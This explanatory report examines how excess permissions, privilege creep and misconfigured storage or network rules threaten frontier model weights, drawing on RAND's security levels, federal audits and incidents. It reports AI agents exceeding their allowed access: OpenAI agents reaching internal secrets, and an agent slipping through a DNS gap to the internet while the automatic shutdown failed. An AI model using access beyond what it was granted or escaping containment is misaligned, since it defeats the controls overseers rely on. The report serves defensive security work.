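# Excess permissions and misconfiguration as a threat to frontier model weights

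## Model weights, permissions and the ways access goes wrong

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that make it up. A training program sets them by feeding the model text and other data, measuring how wrong its output is, and adjusting each number slightly, over and over, until the errors shrink. A frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the best of its time, can have a trillion weights or more. Anyone who copies them can run and alter the model without the developer's involvement.

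Someone can steal model weights without being a very good hacker if too many people, programs and AI agents have access to them (excess permissions), or if a single storage setting is wrong and nobody notices (misconfiguration). Either problem can let an outside attacker skip most of the hard steps, and a disgruntled employee skip nearly all of them.

### Why a copy is so valuable, and so permanent

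Developers also keep training data, source code and network designs secret, but RAND (2024), in a research report on securing model weights, argued for guarding the weights first because everything expensive ends up in them. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both leading models at the time. Reproducing such a model takes that computing power, plus the data and the accumulated engineering tricks, whereas someone with a copy of the weights needs only hardware to run it and knowledge of the network's layout, which the weights themselves may reveal. RAND put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words.

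A developer cannot take back a stolen copy of its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) explains that when a company deliberately publishes a model, a hosting site can later delete the file, which deters casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded it can keep it, run it and pass it on. The same holds for a stolen file. A company can change a stolen password, but it has no equivalent step for stolen weights, because they work on any suitable machine without contacting the developer. The thief can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot monitor or patch the result.

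Size is the only physical inconvenience for someone stealing model weights. A trillion parameters at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes (TB). *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, a newsletter item, gives 1.5 TB for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. RAND counted size as a help to defenders, since a transfer that large is easier to spot or block. It helps only up to a point, because 2 TB fits on a portable drive and takes about four and a half hours to send at one gigabit per second, or under half an hour at ten. Storing each parameter in one byte halves the size and the transfer times, with some loss of quality. A developer also moves terabytes between its own machines every day, so a large transfer looks strange only to someone who knows what ordinary transfers look like.

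### The life of a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights from some point in training. An invented laboratory called Brindle, much simpler than any real developer, illustrates who handles checkpoints. It has sixty staff and a single trillion-parameter model.

Brindle trains its model on thousands of chips, each holding a slice of the weights. Chips fail, so every few hours the training program writes a checkpoint to shared storage, and after a failure the engineers restart from the last good one. These files accumulate, and the test team loads some onto a separate group of machines for evaluation. Researchers then pick a promising checkpoint and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Each fine-tuning run writes a new checkpoint as large as the old one and roughly as valuable. Finally, to serve the finished model to users, Brindle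 needs a copy of the weights on every group of machines that answers requests.

Each of these steps involves identities, meaning accounts that can hold permissions. Some belong to people, some are service accounts that programs use, and a growing number belong to AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks through software tools with little supervision.

| Stage | People | Service accounts | AI agents |
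|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Training engineers, cluster administrators | The training job, which writes checkpoints | An agent that watches the run and restarts failed jobs |
| Storage | Storage administrators | Backup and clean-up programs | An agent that finds old files to delete |
| Evaluation | Test engineers, sometimes outside testers | The test program, which loads the weights | Agents that write and run tests |
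| Fine-tuning | Researchers | Jobs that read one checkpoint and write another | Agents that launch experiments |
| Serving | Engineers on call | Deployment and model-serving software | An agent that diagnoses faults |

RAND divided the uses of model weights slightly differently, into training, research, internal use, a public programming interface and "on-premises" deployment, where another organisation runs the model on its own machines. In on-premises deployment, the developer allows the weights to leave its buildings.

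The column for agents is the newest, and it covers a real risk. OpenAI's agents penetrated the company's own systems and accessed hundreds of stored secrets, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) collected rankings from more than twenty industry leaders, officials and other experts. Frameworks for agents' permissions ranked third in importance, ahead of two proposals for protecting weights with special hardware. The paper discloses that one of its authors co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing agents, but this conflict is probably only a small reason to doubt the ranking, because the experts' scores set the order.

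### Reading, using and administering

People say that somebody "has access to the model" and may mean any of three things.

Reading a model's weights means obtaining the numbers themselves, as a file or from a machine's memory, while using the model means sending it a request and getting an answer. Bengio and colleagues list several ways a developer can let people use a model, from a chat application to an interface through which customers can fine-tune it, and in all of them the weights stay with the developer. In April 2026, Anthropic investigated unauthorized access to Mythos, a model it had restricted to about forty technology firms. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* recounts from Bloomberg's reporting that a small group from a private online forum got in through a computer system meant for outside vendors. The article describes the group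 using the model but doesn't describe anyone taking the weights, and Anthropic could still cut off the group's access.

Separating query access from access to the weights does not fully protect a model. With enough queries, an attacker can train an imitation on the model's answers (distillation) or try to work out some of its parameters (which RAND calls model extraction). The experts RAND consulted mostly agreed that nobody knew how well such attacks would work. The separation is still useful because, as RAND also observed, most work with a model does not require free read access to the full weights. An evaluator who needs only the model's answers can get them without that access.

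Administering is the third kind of access and the easiest to overlook. The engineer who runs Brindle's job scheduler, the software that decides which program runs on which machine, is not on the list of people who may read checkpoints. But she can start a job under the training program's service account, which routinely reads them. Systems like the scheduler count as sensitive tooling, which covers anything that can read, move, alter or run weights, including training code, model-serving software and the stores where a company keeps its passwords and keys.

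### Permissions on paper and in practice

A permission is a rule that lets an identity perform an action on a resource, for example "the test program may read files in the checkpoint store". Writing a separate rule for each person and file would be impractical even at Brindle, so administrators use groups and roles. A group is a set of identities that receive permissions together. A role is a named set of permissions, such as "evaluator", that an administrator can give to a person, a program or a group. RAND's later guide, *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, recommends restricting access to weights by role and keeping the weights on secure servers and off local devices.

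To act as an identity, a person or program has to prove to the system that it is entitled to do so, usually with a secret such as a password, key or token. The system checks only the secret, so the storage can't distinguish the test program from anyone else who has obtained its key.

Least privilege is the rule that an identity gets only the permissions its present task needs. It is hard to apply because someone has to notice when a task ends, and because it is hard to work out an identity's effective access. Effective access means everything an identity can reach, including through other identities, groups and secrets it can use. Suppose Brindle lists five engineers and three service accounts as permitted readers of its best checkpoint. Four other people can run jobs through the scheduler as one of those service accounts, and another eleven researchers can open a shared folder where someone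 once saved the test program's key. The list has eight entries, but twenty-three identities can read the checkpoint, even though nobody has broken a rule. Brindle's staff would have to do a good deal of digging to find the larger number.

### Four faults

Access sprawl is growth in the number of identities, permissions and copies that give access to a resource. In its first year, Brindle keeps its best checkpoint in one place. A year later there are fourteen fine-tuned variants, a backup, a copy on the test machines and another in a second data centre, each with its own administrators. Somebody approved each of these for a sensible reason, but the problem is the total, which nobody approved. RAND lists additional, less secure copies as a separate way to steal weights, and warns that one such copy can undo otherwise comprehensive security.

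Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them falls drastically, perhaps to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. RAND argued that narrower interfaces ease this conflict because they let people do their work without being able to copy the weights. That seems right for evaluators and for most staff who only use the model, but less obviously so for researchers whose job is to modify the weights.

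Unlike sprawl, which concerns a resource, privilege creep concerns a single identity that gradually builds up permissions it no longer needs. Priya joins Brindle as an evaluator, moves to fine-tuning after eight months and then to serving. Each new manager requests the access she needs because she can't work without it, but none asks for her old access to be removed, because keeping it doesn't interrupt her work. By her third year she can read raw checkpoints, start training jobs and change what runs in production. Even if Priya is entirely trustworthy, an attacker who takes over her laptop gets all of that access.

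A misconfiguration is a setting that allows access its owner did not intend. One of Brindle's test engineers wants colleagues to see some result charts, so he opens a storage folder to all staff. The setting also covers everything inside that folder, including a checkpoint. With one click, he has given sixty people and every service account in the "all staff" group read access to the weights. Unlike the grants behind creep and sprawl, which someone wanted at the time, this access was never intended, so nobody has it on a list of things to undo.

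The last fault, unmonitored access, can occur even when every permission is correct. Brindle logs every read of every checkpoint. One Sunday, the test program's account copies 2 TB to a machine it has never used before. The log records the copy, but the alert goes to the mailbox of an engineer who left in the spring. The account was allowed to read the file, so Brindle needed someone to monitor access, and cleaning up permissions would not have helped.

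### RAND's five security levels

Discussions of weight security lean on a scale that RAND introduced in the same 2024 report. Its authors interviewed 32 experts, fourteen of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, catalogued 38 ways to steal weights and sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill. The security levels, SL1 to SL5, match those classes. In RAND's definitions, a system at each level can hold off the following:

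- **SL1:** amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and people who attack targets at random.
- **SL2:** most professional but opportunistic attackers, who make a moderate effort or have no particular target.
- **SL3:** cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees.
- **SL4:** most standard operations by the leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies.
- **SL5:** most top-priority operations by the most capable states, a level that RAND considered out of reach in 2024.

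RAND hedged all five levels, using "likely" for the first four and "could plausibly be claimed" for the fifth. It also listed suggested measures for each level, but said these were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

RAND's scale introduces basic permission controls at its lowest levels, with least privilege and an access log at SL1 and control over copies of the weights at SL2. RAND left insiders out of the SL2 threat model, though it called them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 adds insiders and requires developers to reduce the number of people who can access the weights. A developer can therefore truthfully claim SL2 without having planned for the people best placed to exploit excess permissions. The levels also describe whole systems. If Brindle builds an SL4 vault but leaves a checkpoint in the all-staff folder, an attacker can take the checkpoint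 without breaching the vault.

### The public record on weight theft

Bengio and colleagues state that as of December 2025 no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented. In 2024, RAND had described "at least one known case (and arguably two)" in which a leading model leaked irreversibly, citing news coverage of a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Both statements can be true if a leak doesn't count as theft, and Bengio and colleagues do mention leaks and thefts separately. The distinction matters a great deal to a prosecutor but less to a developer, who has lost control of the weights either way.

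News searches in early December 2026 found no confirmed theft since then, though a handful of searches cannot rule one out. Several cases from that year could be mistaken for weight theft. International Business Times UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms* (2026) reports that in September US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale. Anthropic had made a similar accusation by March, which OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) describes as extraction through networks of mass accounts. Headlines called this "theft", but extraction of this kind uses a model's answers and does not take its weights. The same OECD entry records a clear case of misconfiguration, in which a packaging error led Anthropic to accidentally release 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, but not model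 weights.

The October case looked most like espionage. Prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer over a recording device that the company had found behind a television in an executive conference room. *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that no weights, source code or customer data were taken. By mid-October, no plea had been reported, and nothing released showed what the device had captured. The engineer is presumed innocent.

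The absence of a confirmed case offers little reassurance. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the victim has no missing file to notice. RAND noted that most advanced, persistent intruders go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. Discovery also depends on the developer having looked for a theft. Bengio and colleagues found that some developers commit to securing their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments.

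## How employees and systems collect permissions they no longer need

Privilege creep is the one fault of the four that can develop at a careful company without anyone making an obvious mistake. Changing teams, as Priya did, is only one of its causes.

### Three years at Brindle

Brindle hires Tomas as a data engineer. On his first morning, an administrator adds his account to "research-staff", a group that every technical hire joins. The group's permissions have grown over the years because whenever a new hire lacked one, the administrators granted it to the whole group. Tomas will never use most of these permissions.

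*Information Risk in Financial Institutions* (2007), a field study by Sinclair, Smith and colleagues, draws on visits to several banks and three weeks inside the security group of one investment bank. It reports that a common way to set up a new or transferred employee was to copy the permissions of whoever in the department had the most. The employee therefore started with all the excess permissions that colleague had accumulated over a career.

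In his third month, Tomas needs to compare two checkpoints for a research project, so his manager requests read access to the checkpoint store for him. The comparison takes seven weeks. Tomas then writes up the results and starts on other work, but he keeps his access because Brindle has no form for giving it back.

In Tomas's eighth month, a training run stalls on a Saturday night while the engineer on call is on a plane. The idle chips are costing thousands of dollars an hour, so an administrator gives Tomas control of the job scheduler and he restarts the run. By Monday nobody is thinking about the exception. For *Real Life Challenges in Access-control Management* (2009), Bauer, Cranor and colleagues interviewed thirteen people who managed access to files or buildings at five organisations. One of them, a network administrator, disliked exceptions because it is hard to remember that they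 exist. Four of the interviewees tried to ban exceptions, but Brindle can hardly do that while a training run is stalled.

After fourteen months Tomas moves to the serving team and, like Priya, keeps all his old permissions. Bauer and colleagues describe a real case. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale reported a $7.2 billion trading loss after an employee had moved from monitoring trades to making them. They write that he used access rights he had kept from his old job, along with his knowledge of compliance checks, to trade far beyond the bank's limits.

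By the end of his third year, Tomas has the default group's permissions and access to the checkpoint store, the scheduler and the serving systems. An administrator who noticed might hesitate to remove any of these permissions, because she can't tell what depends on each one. At the investment bank, some employees gave up access to one application and then found they needed it for important work in another.

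Service accounts collect permissions in the same way as employees, but there are fewer occasions to remove them because a program never changes teams or resigns. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) describes an application with 126 permission grants for an image-recognition service that it never calls. The paper groups it with software whose developers request permissions for a feature that they never build or later remove.

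A program's permissions can grow without anyone at the company changing them. Cloud providers offer ready-made sets of permissions, known as managed policies, and update them centrally. In December 2021, Amazon Web Services (AWS) accidentally added permission to read stored files to the managed policy for its support service. AWS had meant to let the service see only metadata.

### Nobody complains about having too much access

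Excess permissions don't trigger error messages, so they are easy to miss. *Multiview* (Shen, Shan and Zhou, 2023), a paper on diagnosing refused requests, observes that users tell administrators when a system denies them access but rarely notice or complain about excess permissions. Administrators tend to discover the excess only after an attacker has exploited it. *A Survey of Access Control Misconfiguration Detection Techniques* (Shen, 2023) contrasts excess permissions with other configuration errors, which crash a program or slow it down and so give engineers something to investigate.

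Administrators who grant too little access hear about it the same day, but they may never find out that they granted too much. When they remove access, a mistake stops somebody's work, while nobody notices a correct removal. Administrators therefore learn from experience to grant access generously and to hesitate before removing it.

Administrators also often aren't told about staff changes. Six of the people Bauer and colleagues interviewed described personnel changes that should have changed someone's access but that nobody had told them about. The network administrator who disliked exceptions tried to disable leavers' accounts as soon as he heard they had left, but departments complained because they had brought in someone else and wanted that person to use the old account.

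Missing access doesn't always produce a complaint either. *How users bypass access control*, a study of 118 people's experiences in a multinational company, warns that the people who make security decisions often don't see authorisation problems. An employee who can't get into a system may borrow a colleague's password to get the work done. This leaves no request on file, and it widens the employee's effective access, which can add to the excess.

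The complaints that do arrive often lead administrators to grant more access than needed. Xu and colleagues, in *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017), found that administrators commonly work by trial and error, loosening one setting after another until the error goes away. Xu and colleagues attribute much of this to error messages, which often give too little information to identify the precise cause. The study covered 486 real cases, some of them from Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites, according to Busch, Klostermeyer and colleagues in *From Paranoia to Compliance* (2026). According to Shen and colleagues, the administrators introduced a security misconfiguration in 38.1% of cases.

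Bad online advice contributes to excess permissions. In one example from Shen and colleagues, a web server can't open a file because it lacks permission on a folder further up. The narrow fix is to give the server that one permission, but people on forums often suggest opening everything below the home folder to everyone. For a different problem with the Apache web server, the answer with the most votes was to switch off its access control completely.

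People who ask strangers for help probably have harder problems, or less experience, than administrators at a well-staffed company, so 38.1% may be too high for an AI developer. In a test that partly addresses this, Shen and colleagues gave five real cases to eleven professionals and nine graduate students. Without help, 44% of the fixes were insecure. With the team's tool, which lists alternative fixes and shows what each would open up, the figure was 2%. The test was small, and the team had an interest in its tool doing well. Still, such a large drop suggests that people grant too much more because they can't see the narrower option than because they don't care. The job has not become easy since 2017. Busch and colleagues found that access control was among the most challenging issues in 316 more recent posts about securing systems.

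### How large the pile gets

A little arithmetic shows why slow removal matters so much. Suppose an identity gains *a* permissions a year, and administrators remove each permission it holds at a rate of *r* a year. A rate of 0.2 means that a permission lasts five years on average. An identity with *N* permissions then gains *a* and loses *rN* each year:

dN/dt = a − rN

The number grows as long as gains exceed losses, and it settles where the two are equal, at *N* = *a*/*r*.

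If Tomas receives 10 grants a year, less than one a month, and needs each for six months, he needs about 10 × 0.5 = 5 permissions at any moment. With a removal rate of 0.2, he ends up with 10/0.2 = 50, so nine-tenths of his access is left over from work he has finished. These figures are invented, but none of them requires an unusually careless company.

Unneeded permissions build up slowly. Tomas starts with no permissions and has about 9 after one year, 23 after three and 32 after five, but from the first year on he needs only about 5.

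If each permission is useful for *d* years, he needs *a* × *d* of them at a time, and the ratio of held to needed is 1/(*rd*), provided permissions typically outlast the need for them. The ratio depends on how fast Brindle removes permissions and how long people need them, not on how many it grants. A stricter approval process that halves the grants would usefully halve the number of permissions Tomas holds, but he would still hold ten times what he needs. Slow removal is worse when projects are short. At the same removal rate, an accountant who needs the same ledger for four years would hold only 1.25 times what she needs.

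The same reasoning gives the number of people who can reach a particular resource, which matters more for model weights. Suppose that each of Brindle's sixty employees gets a project requiring the checkpoint store once every five years on average, and that the project lasts six months. About six people need the store at any time. But each employee without access gains it at a rate of 0.2 a year, and each employee with access loses it at the same rate, so in the long run half the company, or thirty people, has access, not counting anyone who can get in through the scheduler or a saved key. Brindle could get well below the low tens that some of RAND's experts called for without removing access from anyone who is using it.

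Among other simplifications, the model assumes that permissions are removed at a steady rate. In practice, many are removed at once, such as when someone leaves or when managers carry out an access review. The model also assumes that a five-year-old permission is as likely to be removed as a new one, though fewer people are likely to remember what the old one was for. If old permissions are less likely to be removed, more will accumulate than *a*/*r* suggests.

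### Measurements from banks and cloud software

A permissions review at the investment bank provides a rough check on these numbers. The bank was finishing the review while Sinclair and colleagues were there. It covered every application relevant to financial reporting and cut most employees' active permissions by 30 to 50%. Those cuts imply that these employees had held about 1.4 to 2 times the permissions they needed, far less than the tenfold excess in Tomas's case. One possible reason is that banking jobs last longer than six-month projects.

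The cuts are an imperfect measure of the excess. The bank removed too much from many employees, some of whom didn't recognise the name of a program they used every day, and some business units barely took part. Technical staff at the banks joked that you could trace a person's career by looking at their permissions. People in the industry also told the researchers about cases in which 50 to 90% of those with access to a data store still had old access they no longer needed. Insiders chose these examples, so they show how bad the problem can get but are weak evidence of the typical case.

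The banks were also changing faster than anybody could track by hand. During a few months of the review, one group of 3,000 people had 1,000 changes to its organisational structure. The reviewers worked from a snapshot that they refreshed only a few times. Grouping permissions into roles was supposed to make this manageable, but one large retail bank spent two years defining 11,000 roles for its nearly 22,000 applications. A team at another firm estimated that the firm would need more simple roles than it had employees.

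Yeboah-Duako and Datta have much more precise figures for software. They studied "serverless" applications, in which a developer writes small functions and a cloud provider runs them on demand. Their program finds each call to a cloud service in an application's source code, looks up the permission the call requires, and compares the results with the permissions the developers granted. They ran it on 789 open-source AWS applications containing 1,293 functions. The median application had 9 permissions and needed 1, and 47.7% of the applications had more than they needed.

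Their averages look far worse, at 683 permissions granted for every 2.4 required, but a minority of applications accounts for nearly all of that gap. The developers of 184 applications had used wildcards, which are patterns that grant every matching permission at once, such as everything to do with file storage. Those applications averaged 2,878 permissions each, while the other 605 averaged about 15. That works out to about 98% of all the permissions in the sample belonging to the wildcard group. The paper's introduction gives a different pair of averages (419 and 1.55), so the median is the safer figure to use.

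Avoiding wildcards helps considerably, but the program still flagged about 62% of permissions as unnecessary in applications that had no wildcards. One reason is that 88.6% of the applications used a single policy for all their functions, much like Brindle's "research-staff" group. In a small task-management application, five functions shared six permissions although each needed just one. An attacker who took over the function that lists tasks could therefore also delete them. Twelve applications in the sample had permissions that could be used to hide an attack, such as by switching off logs or deleting alarms, and none of the twelve needed them.

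The program can overstate the excess because it misses some calls made through third-party software and counts the permissions for those calls as unnecessary. To test how often this matters, the researchers cut the permissions of several case-study applications and ran them. In a simulated version of AWS, 29 of 31 functions worked as before, compared with 21 on the real service, mainly because many functions wouldn't deploy there. The researchers traced only one failure to a permission they shouldn't have removed. That is reassuring about the method, though 31 functions is a small sample for checking results on 1,293.

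The study can't distinguish permission creep from excess permissions granted at the start, because it captures each application at only one moment. A developer who types a wildcard while setting up a project creates thousands of excess permissions at once. In the model, the permissions an identity starts with matter as well as the ones it gains. An AI developer has to deal with both, and removing old grants from people won't help much if every new service account starts with a wildcard.

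### Old accounts in US federal audits

Access should be easy to remove when an employee leaves, because somebody in personnel knows the date and the person needs no access afterwards. Removing it is also important. Bauer and colleagues cite a study of 49 insider attacks in which 59% of the attackers were former employees and 43% still had authorised access at the time.

US federal agencies are a useful source of evidence because their internal watchdogs, called inspectors general, publish failures that a private company would keep to itself. The most detailed recent figures come from the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, who audited Customs and Border Protection (CBP) between October 2024 and December 2025. *DHS OIG Finds Deficiencies in CBP's IT Access Control* (Jamison, 2026) reports that CBP had failed to promptly disable 20% of the sampled employee accounts and 15%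 of the identified contractor accounts after their holders left. Among employees who had moved to a new position within CBP, 17% still had access they no longer needed.

CBP blamed the failures partly on human error and partly on an inability to track accurately how accounts' access changed over time, according to FedScoop's *CBP begins IT access control overhaul after watchdog finds vulnerabilities*. The second explanation is more worrying, because an agency that can't see changes in access can't notice when accounts accumulate permissions they no longer need. CBP accepted all twelve of the watchdog's recommendations and revoked the excessive privileges the auditors had identified.

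Other audits from 2026 found similar problems, mostly with fewer numbers:

- **Treasury:** Treasury OIG (2026) found four users of the Secure Payment System who still had access more than two business days after leaving, which was the limit. Four people is not many, but this is a system for government payments.
- **Internal Revenue Service:** GAO's *IRS Financial Reporting* (2026), from the auditors who work for Congress, criticised the tax agency for not consistently removing access to some systems when it placed employees on administrative leave. Such people have neither left nor changed jobs, so a process that waits for one of those events can easily miss them.
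- **Nuclear Regulatory Commission:** an audit for fiscal year 2024 recommended that the agency look into ways of identifying inactive accounts. NRC OIG's *Status of Recommendations* still listed this as open in 2026.
- **Veterans Affairs (VA):** VA OIG (2026) published an audit for fiscal year 2025 by an outside firm, CLA, which concluded that the department still faced significant security challenges. Among CLA's criticisms, FedScoop reports, was that the department did not consistently disable the accounts of former holders.

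The VA rejected the findings and all nineteen recommendations, arguing in part that the audit was a snapshot in time. This objection is partly fair for old accounts, because a snapshot includes both accounts that an administrator was about to close and accounts that everyone forgot years ago, and the two carry very different risks.

Nextgov's *Cracks in ICE's access controls increase agency cyber risk, watchdog finds* (2023) reports on a sample of 190 people who had left Immigration and Customs Enforcement. After their last day, 159 of them still had access, and at least 45 days later, 25 still did. If the agency removed a constant share of the remaining accounts each day, its removal rate was about 15 per year, or 75 times the rate in Tomas's example. The agency was slow and left some forgotten accounts, but a departure at least starts some process for removing access, which the end of a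 seven-week project usually doesn't.

### How far this applies to AI developers

None of these samples includes an AI developer. Bauer and colleagues interviewed nobody at a for-profit company or a very large organisation. The serverless applications are public GitHub projects, and many of them probably never protected anything valuable. The federal agencies are much older than any AI company, and CBP alone has more than 67,000 personnel. The investment bank is perhaps the closest match, with its highly paid staff, valuable secrets and constant reorganisation, but that study is from 2007. The evidence also overrepresents problems, because auditors write up failures and people post on forums when they are stuck.

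So the percentages don't transfer to AI companies, but the mechanism very likely does. It only requires that people notice when a system refuses them access and don't notice when it allows too much, and engineers at AI companies are probably no different.

Developers are well placed to remove access automatically when people leave, because many of their staff could write software that ties access to personnel records. One university in the interviews had done this for its entry cards. But this would only deal with departures. Research also tends to consist of short projects, for which the model predicts the highest ratio of held to needed permissions, and it relies on many service accounts and agents that aren't in the personnel records.

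A young company can also look much better than it is. If a developer has tripled its staff in two years, most of its employees still have few permissions, even if nobody ever removes one. A better test is to divide the number of permissions removed in the past year by the average number held. Suppose Brindle's sixty employees have 20 permissions each, 1,200 in all, and its administrators removed 120 last year. The removal rate is only 0.1, so if each employee receives ten new permissions a year, the average is heading toward 100.

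## How one wrong setting exposes a protected resource

A test engineer at Brindle opened his folder to all staff, thinking he was sharing some charts, and instantly gave everyone access to the checkpoint store. Privilege creep would take years to spread that access to half the company.

One wrong setting can expose a protected file because most storage systems grant a request if any rule allows it. If one of Brindle's rules gives eight people read access to a file and another gives it to all staff, then all staff can read the file and the first rule no longer restricts anyone. Some systems also support rules that deny access and override the others, but an administrator must have already written one.

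### Storage that is public by default

A new file needs an access setting as soon as it is created, so the software supplies a default. Suppose Brindle's staff upload 500 files a year to some system and forget to choose a setting for one in a hundred. If the default is private, then five times a year a colleague can't open a file and complains. With a public default, the same five mistakes leave files open to the world, and nobody complains.

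*Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic kept its website's content in a system that made everything staff uploaded public unless someone marked it private. This included files that had never appeared on the site. Anyone with some technical knowledge could query the system for a list of its files without logging in.

Fortune, which broke the story, asked Alexandre Pauwels, a security researcher at the University of Cambridge, to review the material. He found nearly 3,000 unpublished files. Many were old banners and logos, but some described an unreleased model that Anthropic called its most capable yet, and others described a private retreat for European chief executives. Fortune told Anthropic on 26 March 2026, and the company closed access that day. Fortune's report doesn't give a start date for the exposure or name anyone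 who read the files other than Fortune and the experts it consulted.

Anthropic blamed "human error in the CMS configuration" (a CMS is the software that manages a website's content). Human error is only part of the explanation, because people forget to change settings at a fairly steady rate, and when the default is public, each lapse publishes something.

### A group that means everyone

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs a network for sharing sensitive but unclassified information with other agencies, local police, foreign partners and companies. One part of it, HSIN-Intel, holds intelligence reports and is open only to vetted government intelligence professionals. On 15 March 2023, a contract developer changed HSIN-Intel's permissions from a limited group to "everyone", which meant every user of the wider network.

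*Mitigation Measure for Preliminary Inquiry No. 2023-03* (Wainstein, 2024) is the department intelligence chief's response to an internal inquiry into the change. The inquiry found that the developer had been trying to clear a warning banner about permissions. Changing the permissions cleared it, but the developer had never worked with the network before and didn't fully understand what else the change would do. The developer and a supervisor both described this sort of troubleshooting as trial and error. Xu and colleagues found that administrators deal with refused requests the same way.

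The mistake lasted eight weeks. A team studying how customers used the service noticed it on 9 May, and the department corrected it on 11 May. By then, people without approval had opened 439 reports a total of 1,525 times. Private-sector users made 518 of those views, and people who were not US citizens made 46. The mistake did less harm than it could have, because most of the government viewers could have applied for access anyway and none of the unapproved users could download or save a report. Still, one report contained a law enforcement officer's home address and details of the officer's family.

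Far more people could have viewed the reports than did. *Sensitive Intel Exposed* (Alger, 2025) relays WIRED's reporting that the platform was open to "thousands" of users. DHS could count the actual views because it had kept records of them, but it still had to interpret them. Its privacy office first rated the incident as minimal to low impact, apparently without examining any of the reports.

The same fault appeared again in October 2026 at the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing. Will (2026) reports in *GSA exposed sensitive information to all agency users on Google Drive* that the agency's watchdog found Social Security numbers, building security information and vendors' proposals shared with every user, including contractors. An "all users" group grows with every hire and every new contract, though it can look safe because it is limited to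 the organisation's accounts.

### A link that opens too much for too long

Cloud storage services let people share files through a signed link, which works for anyone who has it. In Microsoft's version, the user chooses what the link covers (one file, one folder-like container or the whole storage account), what it permits, and when it expires. The user's browser then signs these choices with the account's master key. The storage system checks the signature and expiry date on each request, but not who is making it.

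In July 2020, Microsoft AI researchers put one of these links in a public code repository so that others could download their open image-recognition models. Wiz, the security company that found the link, reports in *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* that all three choices were wrong. The link covered the entire storage account, and it allowed users to delete and overwrite files as well as read them. It was first set to expire on 5 October 2021, but the next day someone extended it to 2051, presumably because the downloads had stopped working. Microsoft (2023) recommends an hour or less for such links.

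The account held 38 TB of private data, including backups of two former employees' computers. In the backups, Wiz found passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. Nineteen checkpoints the size of Brindle's would fit in 38 TB, although neither company mentions unreleased weights among the files. Wiz reported the link on 22 June 2023 and Microsoft cancelled it two days later, ending almost three years of exposure. Microsoft said that the link had exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. Neither company's report establishes whether anyone besides Wiz had used the link. An owner can track the use of such links only by switching on logging for each storage account separately, which costs extra.

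The storage account would have looked private to an administrator who inspected it. The browser creates these links, so Microsoft's cloud has no record of which ones exist. Cancelling one means replacing the master key, which also breaks every other link signed with it. Microsoft said the feature had no flaw, whereas Wiz, which sells tools for finding such links, blamed its design. Wiz has the stronger argument because a company can't review permissions it has no record of, even though the feature worked as the researchers configured it.

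Permission to overwrite files was a separate danger because it would have let an attacker do a lot of damage without stealing anything. The model files were checkpoints in a format that can run code when someone loads them, so an attacker could have planted malicious code in them and waited for other researchers to download them.

Microsoft's scanner, which searches the company's public repositories for exposed secrets, had found this link, but Microsoft wrongly marked the finding as a false alarm.

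### A network rule with a gap in it

The last type of error concerns the routes between machines. Brindle blocks its training machines from the internet but adds exceptions so that they can get software updates and look up one another's addresses. An engineer adds an exception for a week's work, and it stays in place after the work ends. Assessment teams from NSA and CISA, the US agencies for signals intelligence and civilian cyber defence, often got into networks that control physical equipment through special-purpose, forgotten or accidental connections (NSA and CISA, 2023). The teams had been assured that those networks had no possible connection to the office network.

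OpenAI found such a gap on 20 September 2026. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that an agent working on an information-search test sent queries to a public chatbot, although it should have had no internet access. The fault, which OpenAI called "a gap in our controls over network restrictions", was in the restrictions on DNS, the service that translates website names into network addresses.

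Monitoring worked better than containment. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Neither article describes any loss of weights. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

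The opening at DHS went unnoticed for almost eight weeks, and Microsoft's link stayed open for almost three years. At OpenAI, the agent was already inside the restricted environment and had a task that internet access would help with. An agent that tries one approach after another can find an obscure gap within minutes, even one that no employee would notice in years.

### How common these faults are

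NSA and CISA's advisory lists the ten most common misconfigurations in large organisations. It draws on the agencies' simulated attacks, security assessments and incident responses at the Defense Department, civilian agencies, state and local governments and private companies. CISA's assessment teams alone examined more than 1,000 sections of networks. The list includes default settings, weak divisions between parts of a network and shared drives with overly loose permissions. The teams regularly found drives containing readable passwords, including some belonging to administrators of the whole network.

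The advisory draws on a lot of experience, but it doesn't report how many of the networks had each fault or rank the ten items by importance. Many of the assessments covered Microsoft Windows systems, while AI developers train models mostly on Linux. The agencies also count late software updates and easily cracked passwords as misconfigurations. The list is good evidence that these faults persist in well-run organisations, but it isn't evidence of how often AI developers have them.

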